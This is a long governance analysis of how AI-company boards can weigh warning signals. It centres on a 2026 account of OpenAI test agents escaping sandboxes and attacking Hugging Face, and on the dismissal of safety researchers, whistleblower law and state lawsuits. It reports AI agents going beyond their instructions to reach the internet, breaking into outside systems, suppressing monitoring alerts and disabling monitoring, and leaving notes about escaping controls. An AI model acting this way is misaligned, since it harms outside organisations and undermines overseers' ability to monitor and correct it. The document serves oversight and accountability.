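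OpenAI's reason for investigating is the clearest, because it has published the alert that started its investigation. Anthropic's timing fits a search of old test records that began after OpenAI's disclosure, and Meta's announcement a few weeks later could have the same explanation. The dates don't prove this, since both companies may already have been investigating. Google confirmed its incident in September, but companies often confirm incidents after someone asks about them, so Google may not have chosen the timing.

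The incidents at Anthropic and Google happened before the Hugging Face breach, but the public heard about them only afterwards. Either the companies did not know about them, in which case their monitoring had failed much as OpenAI's had, or they knew and said nothing until a competitor had made such news less shocking. Their directors can find out which by comparing the date of the first internal report with the date of the announcement.

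### When a rival's incident is a warning

OpenAI had a warning from a rival before its own agents escaped. In April, Anthropic described how a researcher had challenged an early version of its Mythos model to get out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then took further, unrequested steps to reach the wider internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. OpenAI could reasonably have treated the episode as a demonstration rather than an accident, because the researcher had told Mythos to escape. But Mythos also took steps that nobody had requested, and OpenAI's agents did the same in May.

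Anthropic could have learned more from the same episode. At least one of the three breaches it announced in July happened that April, when the company already knew that a model might go further than its instructions. If it had checked its other tests then, it might have found the problem three months earlier.

A director should learn more from a competitor's accident when its cause is common to other companies. The Hugging Face breach grew out of common practices, such as rewarding models for finishing difficult tasks and testing their hacking ability with some safeguards removed. METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, as The Decoder reported in July. Any developer that ran such hacking tests therefore had good reason to think its own agents might have escaped without anyone noticing, and later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google confirmed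 this concern.

A court would probably not treat a rival's incident as a red flag by itself. In the Regions case, McCormick did not count the regulator's order against another bank as one, but Regions' board did at least compare that bank's practices with its own. If a comparison shows the same fault, the directors have a warning about their own company, and knowing what happened to the rival makes it harder for them to claim that they did not understand the danger.

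The comparison need not take long. If OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic needed no more than nine days to find and announce three breaches. Even if the search began earlier, a board can ask for a first answer within weeks, at a fraction of the cost of a stolen database or a halted training programme. Beyond one-off searches, METR wants companies to keep a systematic log of such incidents and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. At OpenAI, such a log might have led the same person to see the reports of late May, June 27 and July 5.

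A developer that has announced no incident is not necessarily safer than Anthropic or Meta. It may have searched carefully and found nothing, searched only the tests it already suspected, or not searched at all. Its directors can tell which is true if they know which tests staff checked, what dates those tests covered, and whether the records came from a source that the agents could not alter.

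## Complaints by dismissed researchers and state authorities at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. They denied it and said the company was in danger of losing its ability to monitor its own models. State attorneys general were already demanding records about the breach, and California sued six weeks later. OpenAI's directors therefore had to decide how seriously to take unproven accusations from former employees and governments.

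### The dispute over readable reasoning

To investigate the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff read its agents' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable but would leave investigators less to read.

Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper that urged developers to keep this reasoning readable. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how the question came up again in the summer of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted it in an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.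 By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the version he sent Greenblatt.

On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he also worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor. OpenAI's security staff looked for the source of the leak. They questioned the three researchers and others, told Balesni that they suspected Greenblatt, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later. Greenblatt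 denies leaking anything, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

The three researchers recall different explanations. Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for its review of the breach, says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Balesni and Korbak say that company leaders also cited the disappearing messages. Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong. All three say OpenAI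 never told them in writing which information they had mishandled.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

On October 8 the researchers published a four-page letter urging OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, honour its promise to embed outside safety assessors, and let staff speak openly with outside experts. They feared the company would use their dismissals to limit METR's access. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

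The Wall Street Journal reports that the researchers addressed the letter to the board, while CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that they sent it to OpenAI's leadership. The difference could matter in a lawsuit, but the letter attracted so much publicity that a director would struggle to claim not to have known about it.

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it tolerated good-faith mistakes and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. It agreed with the researchers that keeping advanced models monitorable would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to anyone's communication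 with METR. That is hard to reconcile with the reason Korbak says he heard.

No board inquiry into the dismissals is publicly known. The investigation OpenAI described was internal, and the company's security staff conducted the interviews.

OpenAI had legitimate reasons to protect its designs. A leak could help competitors copy a technique that makes models harder to monitor, the outcome the researchers most wanted to avoid. Anthropic also did not let its staff share model architectures with METR, because of the risk of leaks. When chats with a suspected leaker have been deleted, a company cannot check what its employees told him. Korbak answers that disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. In 2023 Sutskever sent his memo to OpenAI's directors in a disappearing email.

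### Why managers cannot settle the dispute

A board that asked only OpenAI's managers about the dismissals would hear only one side of the argument. Korbak had complained internally that METR would get too little access to investigate the breach. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. It is not publicly known who decided to dismiss the three researchers. If that person had also argued with them about METR, the person's explanation could be sincere and still leave out whatever supported the researchers' side. Anyone who approved the dismissals also has a personal interest in a finding that they were justified.

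The directors could learn a good deal from records that predate the dispute, including the company's rules on outside contacts as they stood in August and any message that authorised Balesni to speak to Greenblatt. They should also ask how OpenAI treated the other employees its security staff questioned. If some of those employees had used Signal with outside researchers and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need a better explanation for dismissing these three.

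Balesni says he discussed his proposal with a member of the board, who could quickly confirm or deny this. That director should give evidence but leave the inquiry to someone else, because the findings would cover their own conduct.

If the inquiry found that all three had broken the rules, the directors would know that OpenAI had grounds to dismiss them, but would learn nothing about whether anyone could read the next model's reasoning. A complainant's misconduct affects a safety complaint when the board has only that person's word for what happened, for instance in a private conversation. Regardless of what anyone did on Signal, OpenAI can test how often its monitors catch a model misbehaving.

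OpenAI itself has published evidence of problems with monitoring. In early October, it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These reports show that the researchers' general concern deserved the board's attention, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. Chancellor McCormick likewise gave weight to the complaint of the lawyer Regions Bank had fired, despite the lawyer's grievances. OpenAI's reports don't show, however, that Astra's design hides its reasoning.

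### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the statute, or a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that what they report is true. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or correct the problem.

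Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

Korbak and Balesni probably held the kind of job SB 53 covers, since both had helped investigate the breach. It is less certain that Wang did. The harder problem for all of them is that METR and Redwood are not on the law's list of protected recipients, so it would not protect a message to Greenblatt even if it described a serious danger. Balesni's conversation with a director might qualify, but he would have to show that he described a specific danger rather than only arguing for an industry agreement on future designs.

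An employee who got past these obstacles would have a considerable advantage. Once they show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. OpenAI has said that the use of Signal was not the sole reason for the dismissals, so in such a case it would have to show that its other reasons were legitimate too, and that together they would have been enough. None of the three is known to have brought a claim under SB 53.

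US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report concerns to regulators, members of Congress or their own company. It would cover reports of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if no one has broken a law. A worker could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, sue in federal court. Companies could not use employment contracts to remove these rights.

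The federal bill would not clearly protect conversations with outside assessors either. This gap is awkward because developers increasingly invite such assessors in, and employees may be unsure what they are allowed to tell them. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for these conversations. A board could ask for such rules without first deciding whether he deserved to lose his job.

### The 2024 complaint to the SEC

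In July 2024, two months after Vox reported on OpenAI's exit agreements, whistleblowers complained about the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged that its employment, severance and confidentiality agreements illegally discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. They said the restrictions included requiring employees to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower payment from the government.

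An SEC rule prohibits anyone from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, which has enforced the rule against both private and listed companies. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC does not appear to have announced an outcome.

Directors could have checked the 2024 complaint in an afternoon because it concerned the wording of standard contracts. The 2026 dismissals are much harder to assess because directors would have to establish OpenAI's motive. But the earlier complaint gave them more reason to look into the dismissals, since employees were again claiming that OpenAI discouraged them from speaking to outsiders. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state has since made a similar allegation that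 the company discouraged employees from speaking up about safety.

### Letters, questions and subpoenas

Two weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to the company. They told it to preserve all potentially relevant records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they were safe (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) calls the letter a formal legal notice. The letter even covered notes that an agent might have left "for future versions of itself" about escaping OpenAI's controls.

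Both sides of the October dispute could cite the letter. Korbak says he used Signal as well as OpenAI's internal Slack to communicate with Greenblatt, who was helping METR analyse the logs of the breach. If they let messages about the breach disappear after early August, they may have lost records that the states wanted, although OpenAI is not known to have given this as a reason for the dismissals. But fifteen attorneys general had warned OpenAI against retaliation less than two months before it dismissed three safety employees, so any director who had read the letter had a reason to ask how the company had reached that decision.

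The letter is less useful as evidence of what happened in July. Pennsylvania's announcement even says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, when the model that did most of the damage was only for internal use. Alabama, one of the fifteen states, also issued a subpoena, which requires a company to produce documents or testimony.

On September 10, Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer 16 questions and hand over records, and called the decision to continue testing reckless. His evidence came from OpenAI's own August account, which described how the agents quickly re-established their message board after tests resumed (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen asked the company the same day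 to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models. OpenAI pointed to its investigation and published report.

McCormick saw no cause for alarm in the senators' letters to Regions, which asked for general information and a pause in overdraft fees. Hawley's letter was more pointed because it criticised a specific OpenAI decision. A director could use it to ask who restarted the hacking tests on July 7 and whether that person knew about the earlier sightings.

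On September 30 an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that the agency was investigating the leading AI developers. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) describes the investigation as following the Hugging Face breach, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role. Either way, an industry-wide investigation gives OpenAI's directors little information about their own company, and such investigations can take years.

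Delaware's Department of Justice then subpoenaed OpenAI, Baker (2026) reported on November 2 in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The subpoena deserved particular attention because Delaware had approved OpenAI's new corporate structure only a year earlier, subject to safety conditions.

### What California and Delaware can demand

California and Delaware have more power over OpenAI than other states do, because a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California controls the company. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, their attorneys general wrote to the charity's board in 2025 that its restructuring plan "is subject to review" and urged it to "amplify safety". On October 28, 2025, after an investigation of about a year and a half, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he had secured concessions. In the California Department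 of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said they would keep charitable assets in charitable use, make safety a priority and keep OpenAI in California.

California's agreement is binding and requires a committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to a POLITICO report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Delaware's conditions set out the powers of this Safety and Security Committee, including the power to halt a release. They also require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the Group's board but may attend its meetings and is entitled to the safety information its directors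 receive.

Most states can ask whether OpenAI misled consumers or exposed their data. California and Delaware can also ask whether the committee did what the agreements require. They could demand to know when the committee first heard that agents were escaping their tests, whether it ever reviewed the research model that attacked Hugging Face, and whether Kolter received everything the Group's directors did. If OpenAI had broken a binding commitment, either state could ask a court to enforce it. Both states can also hold the charity's directors to account.

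The condition about the mission could make a delay much harder to defend. Even if no statute required a necessary safeguard, directors of OpenAI Group who postponed it to protect revenue would be weighing something Delaware told them to ignore.

### California's suit

Bonta had opened an investigation into the breach by early September. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) dates his subpoena to that month, while International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates it to October. Both may be right, because the state refers to more than one subpoena. On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. He named no director, but the suit allows up to 100 more defendants to be added.

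California claims that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests models and that it let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a considerable number of people and its potential harm outweighs its social value. It wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

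If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two companies would together owe $400,000 in penalties. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted every misleading statement or every person who saw one. An order restricting how OpenAI tests its models would probably cost the company more than the penalties.

According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. But the company reported these cases itself, and nobody has shown that all of them were attacks. Some may have involved an agent opening a forbidden website, and others a break-in. Directors can infer from the number that such incidents were frequent, but not how serious most of them were.

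On November 22, in the latest public step in the case, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "disregarded red flags and failed to keep its models secure", Reuters reported. He was using "red flags" in its everyday sense and describing the company rather than its directors. In the introduction to his complaint, he alleges more carefully that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. Whether directors ignored the signs or missed them would decide a red-flags claim under Delaware law, because only directors who ignored a sign could be liable. The introduction does not describe what any director knew.

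The complaint also appears wrong about how OpenAI discovered the breach. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own monitoring alerted staff to the breach, and they then called Hugging Face. This mistake, if it is one, does not weaken the allegation that OpenAI should have acted in May or June, but directors should check each allegation against the company's records before relying on it.

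In a statement reported by Smalley, OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. It said that since the breach it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta has sued only OpenAI, though he said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

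The defence has some merit, because OpenAI's conduct looks less reckless if no developer knew how to contain such agents. The state can answer that a company that does not know how to contain an agent should not test it with its safeguards removed. Either way, the argument is not reassuring for the board, because a problem that every laboratory has is likely to happen again.

The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI told Myrow that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not stonewalled. Directors can check this by comparing what the state subpoenaed with what managers sent. They should do so soon, because managers who withhold records from a state may also be withholding them from the board.

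OpenAI faces other state suits over harm that ChatGPT has allegedly done to its users. In June, the Florida Attorney General's Office sued the company and Sam Altman, alleging that they disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside OpenAI. These suits concern a different danger and provide little evidence about whether OpenAI can contain its agents, but they could lead a director to ask whether warnings about both dangers stalled at the same point on their way to the board.

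No court has ruled on California's claims. Unless the case settles, it could produce a fuller account of the breach, because each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow he saw this as one of the case's main potential benefits. Stockholders could then use anything that became public about what the directors knew.

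### From a question to a finding

| Step | At OpenAI | What the authority needs | What directors can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Hawley's 16 questions | An interest in the subject | Which decisions look hardest to defend from outside |
| Subpoena | Alabama, California, Delaware | Legal power to investigate | Which records and events investigators care about |
| Complaint | California's suit | Allegations that its lawyers will defend in court | Specific claims to compare with the company's records |
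| Finding | None yet about the agents | Evidence that a court or regulator has weighed | What probably happened, and whether it was illegal |

Directors should read a subpoena themselves rather than rely on a manager's summary. Boeing's directors knew the Federal Aviation Administration had sent letters of investigation, but no one showed that they knew what the letters were about. A subpoena lists what officials want to see, and a director can ask for the same documents. It does not mean the company has done anything wrong.

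A finding leaves the least room for doubt, but it usually comes too late to be a warning. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced its findings about Regions in 2022, more than a year after the bank stopped charging the fees and almost three years after its lawyer complained about them. If a board waited for that much certainty about AI agents, the company would keep testing them in the meantime.

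OpenAI had counted the 80 incidents itself, so its directors could have learned about them without waiting for the state. They can ask when each one happened, whether the agent reached anyone else's system, and which manager heard about it first. If any director learned the number from California's complaint, that alone is a good reason to investigate what OpenAI's managers report to the board.

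## How a board can tell a warning from noise

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI lost several senior safety staff, its agents broke into another company, three dismissed researchers accused it of neglecting safety, and California sued it. A board would have time for little else if it fully investigated every such signal, but if it waited for proof, it would usually act after the damage was done. Directors can sort signals by asking the same questions about each one, and simple arithmetic can help them decide how much the answers should change their minds.

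### Ten signals compared

To tell a warning from noise, a board can ask how specific the signal was, how directly its source knew the facts, whether anyone could check it, and whether independent sources agreed. It can also ask whether the problem returned after a claimed fix, how much harm it could do, and whether managers had a reason to play it down. Several entries in the table rest on allegations that no court has tested.

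| Signal | Specific? | Closeness of source | Checkable? | Independent support | Back after a claimed fix? | Possible harm | Managers' reason to play it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air crash, Boeing, 2018 | Yes | The crash itself | Yes, by engineers | Press reports | Second crash within five months | Hundreds of deaths | Sales of its best-selling jet |
| FDA letters, Teligent, 2016–21 | Yes | Inspectors in the plant | Yes | Managers' private emails | Yes, repeatedly | Unsafe drugs | Approvals for products |
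| Lawyer's complaint, Regions, 2019 | Yes | Deputy general counsel | Yes | Federal Reserve bulletin | Fees never stopped | Refunds and penalties | Fee revenue |
| Incorrect stamping, Boeing, 2021–23 | Yes | Managers with factory data | Yes | Unclear | Yes, at a steady rate | Defective aircraft | Production targets |
| Claims about safety reviews, OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Senior officers, partly second-hand | Yes, in written approvals | Some, from directors' own experience | No fix claimed | Unclear | The chief executive's job |
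| Leike's resignation, OpenAI, 2024 | Partly | Led the team | Yes, on computing power | Unclear | No fix claimed | Loss of control of future AI | Priority for products |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, 2026 | No | Mixed | No | Many signers, one text | Not applicable | Loss of control of future AI | Little; some managers signed |
| Sandbox reports, OpenAI, May–July 2026 | Yes | Staff with logs | Yes | Three separate sightings | Yes, within about a day | Attacks on outsiders | Delay to tests |
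| Coxon's resignation, Anthropic, 2026 | No | Four months, not in safety | Barely | Two colleagues, in general terms | Not applicable | Mass deaths | A planned share sale |
| Researchers' letter, OpenAI, October 2026 | Partly | Two had investigated the breach | Yes, by testing monitors | OpenAI's own research, in part | No fix claimed | Models nobody can monitor | Managers had dismissed them |

The size of the possible harm does little to help a board tell strong signals from weak ones. The industry letter and Coxon's posts concern some of the worst outcomes in the table but give a board almost nothing to investigate, because people can fear a catastrophe without knowing which decision at which company would cause it. Severity matters more once there is a claim to check, so a director should spend more time on a report that an agent has attacked outsiders than on one about a late document.

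How easily a claim can be checked is the best guide to what a board should do first. Checkable claims take less work to settle, though they are not necessarily more likely to be true.

Some evidence suggests that people close to the facts make better sources. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 percent worked for the organisation they accused, and at least 90 percent knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but more than 80 percent made their last report to someone outside it. A public accusation may therefore come at the end of a long dispute, and a director should ask what the person told managers earlier and how the managers replied. The sample contains only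 well-known whistleblowers who succeeded in exposing something, so a board can't use it to estimate how often insiders' complaints turn out to be right.

Directors can easily overcount independent support. Sutskever's memo relied on Murati's screenshots, so it did not independently confirm her account, even though it came from a second officer. The many signers of the industry letter all endorsed the same few paragraphs. The three sightings at OpenAI were stronger support because staff noticed the agents on separate occasions and for different reasons.

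A board should worry more about a problem that comes back after a fix than about a new one of the same size. The danger remains, and the managers who said they had dealt with it were wrong about the cause or the remedy. The agents quickly got back onto the internet after OpenAI's repair in July, which was a good reason to doubt the repair.

Managers had some reason to play down nearly every signal in the table, so a motive by itself is poor evidence that they did. Motives are more useful for deciding whose answer a board can accept. In 2016, whistleblowers at the medical company MiMedx reported that it was inflating its revenue. The company denied this and sued two employees, but an internal investigation later confirmed the misconduct and the company had to correct its accounts, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* (2019).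 A denial from the accused managers should barely change a director's view unless they support it with records.

### Seven departures in a month

The numbers in the following examples are invented. An AI developer has 200 safety staff, and 15 percent leave in a normal year. That is 30 a year, or 2.5 a month. Then seven leave in one month, and a newspaper calls it an exodus.

If people decide to leave independently and the underlying rate stays at 2.5 departures a month, monthly departures follow a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly k departures in a month is e^(−2.5) × 2.5^k / k!. The chance of seven or more is one minus the sum of the chances of zero to six, or about 1.4 percent.

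The chance of this many departures in a given month by luck is only 1.4 percent, but the chance of at least one such month in a year is about 16 percent. Across five developers of the same size, it rises to about 58 percent. Reporters who cover the whole industry will therefore often have such a month to write about, even if nothing is wrong at any of the developers.

Real departures are not independent, because colleagues leave together to start a company or wait for the same date to collect their shares. If everyone left in pairs, at the same average rate, the chance of seven or more departures in a month would be about 3.8 percent, nearly three times as high as if they left independently. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* points out that poor safety management can also make workers want to leave, and this is the common cause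 a board hopes to detect. Directors should find out what the seven had in common. Their leaving is weak evidence of a safety problem if four of them joined the same start-up, and much stronger evidence if all seven had been testing the next model.

The 1.4 percent is also not the chance that the company is fine. To estimate that, directors need the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable a signal is if there is a serious problem than if there is none. If a serious problem doubled the departure rate to five a month, the chance of seven or more departures in a month would be about 24 percent, 17 times the normal 1.4 percent. If people left in pairs, the ratio would be only about 6. It would fall further if something harmless, such as a rival's hiring campaign, could also double the rate.

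### Combining two signals

Before any signal arrives, the directors of this invented company put the chance of a serious hidden problem at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. After allowing for ordinary causes, they give the seven departures a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 19, which raises the chance of a problem to about 17 percent.

The next week, an engineer reports that managers skipped a required safety test. The engineer doesn't know any of the seven. The directors give the report a ratio of 6, which raises the odds to 24 to 19, or a chance of about 56 percent.

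If the report comes instead from a friend of the seven who heard about the test from them, it largely repeats what the departures had already suggested. The directors give it a ratio of 1.5, which makes the odds 6 to 19 and the chance about 24 percent. The same allegation can be worth more or less to the board depending on where the information came from. For OpenAI's directors in 2023, what Toner had already learned about missing approvals therefore added more to Murati's account than Sutskever's memo did.

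A signal with a ratio below 1 lowers the estimate. Coxon's remark that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety is one such signal.

Nobody can measure these ratios precisely. A director who gave the departures a ratio of 2 would put the chance of a problem at about 10 percent, and a colleague who chose 8 would put it at about 30 percent. Writing the numbers down still helps, because the two can see that they disagree about why safety staff leave, which they can investigate.

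### The cost of asking and the cost of halting

How worried directors need to be depends on the action they are considering. In the invented company, the hidden problem would cost $1 billion if nobody dealt with it. For $100,000, the directors can have somebody interview staff and check the test records for a few days, with a 50 percent chance of finding the problem in time to prevent the loss. Halting work on the model for a month would cost $200 million and have an 80 percent chance of preventing the loss.

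Asking is worthwhile if the chance of a problem, times 50 percent, times $1 billion, is more than $100,000, which is true for any chance above 0.02 percent, or one in 5,000. By the same calculation, a halt is worthwhile only if that chance is above 25 percent.

At the starting estimate of 5 percent, the questions would prevent an expected loss of $25 million, 250 times what they cost. The board should therefore ask some questions routinely, before anyone resigns. At 17 percent, a halt would save an expected $139 million, less than it would cost. At 24 percent it would save $192 million, still just under its cost, and at 56 percent it would save about $447 million and clearly be worth it. The decision to halt therefore depends on whether the second report was independent of the first.

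Directors should normally ask questions first, because doing so costs little and the answers will often move the estimate well above or below 25 percent. The exception is when harm could happen while they are asking. A halt that costs $200 million a month costs less than $7 million a day, so a pause of a day or two can be sensible at a much lower probability than a long one. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts fits this reasoning.

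The results depend heavily on the assumed loss. If it were $10 billion, halting work for a month would be worthwhile if the chance of that loss were above 2.5 percent. The hypothetical board started at 5 percent, so by this calculation it should halt work before any signal arrived. That would be a mistake, because it treats the chance of any serious problem as the chance of the worst one. Directors should estimate the two separately, and should count harm to the public even where the company would never have to pay for it.

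### What the number of complaints means

A rise in internal complaints may be a good sign, even though a board might take it to mean that the company is getting worse. Research by two professors, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, suggests this pattern. They studied the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies, which received reports about subjects such as accounting, harassment, theft and workplace safety. The data covered nearly two million reports, according to Audit Analytics.

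*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that companies whose use of their internal whistleblowing system was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely companies typically differ) had 3.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 percent less in settlements. Over three years the differences were 6.9 percent and 20.4 percent. It found no sign that heavier internal use went with more reports to regulators.

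The companies with the most complaints did not have more lawsuits, as they should have if more complaints simply meant more wrongdoing. Stubben and Welch think the reports help managers deal with problems early. Their data fit that explanation but can't prove it, because the companies that used their reporting systems most were also older and more profitable, while those with weaker governance tended to use them less. A well-run company may encourage complaints and avoid lawsuits for the same reasons. The study also provides little evidence about complaints concerning dangerous AI models, which would make up a tiny share of the two million reports, if there were any.

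Directors have reason not to praise a manager for having few complaints, because staff may be afraid to report problems or may not recognise them. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* surveyed 349 nurses and found that only 33 percent correctly recognised a near miss, and 50.7 percent rarely or never reported one. Automated monitoring calls for the same caution. Matera notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that a fall in alerts can be as worrying as a spike.

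A change in complaints within one company still deserves attention. If a testing team that normally files two complaints a year files nine in a month, all about the same model, the board should not be reassured by the finding that companies whose hotlines are heavily used face fewer lawsuits.

### Near misses that look like successes

A board can easily take a near miss as good news because no harm resulted. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager similarly to the successful one, although luck had prevented a failure. They rated the manager who failed significantly differently. In a second set of studies, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option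 than people who did not. They felt safer, even though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

Sociologists call the long-term version of this mistake the normalization of deviance, in which people break a safety rule so often without disaster that breaking it comes to seem normal. The term comes from a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to its seals on earlier flights. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. In the end, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The paper argues that each new generation of AI models should have its own safety evidence, whatever happened with the last one.

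Between 1990 and 2007, US airlines improved after a near miss only if it belonged to a recognised type that had already caused accidents, according to Georgetown University McDonough School of Business' *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*. AI developers have had few accidents to learn from. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that they also have no standard way to classify incidents and no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. Before July 2026, a message board built by AI agents would have fitted no category of known danger, which may partly explain why staff who saw one let it continue.

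A count of near misses means little without the number of chances for one to occur. In one month, aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times in Atlanta and 5 times in Memphis. But Atlanta had 253,360 encounters between aircraft and Memphis had 16,433, so the rate was more than three times as high in Memphis, though five events are too few to be sure. Similarly, OpenAI admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times, which would be a far higher rate in a thousand tests than in ten million.

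Near misses are sometimes a good reason to feel reassured. The risk consultant Sandman (2014), in *interpreting near misses*, points out that people who don't know how often a near miss turns into an accident can learn something each time it doesn't. If a hundred similar near misses have passed without an accident, the chance of an accident each time is probably below about 3 percent. OpenAI's staff had seen only three near misses, too few to support any such conclusion. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, which is a poor assumption for models that become more capable every few months.

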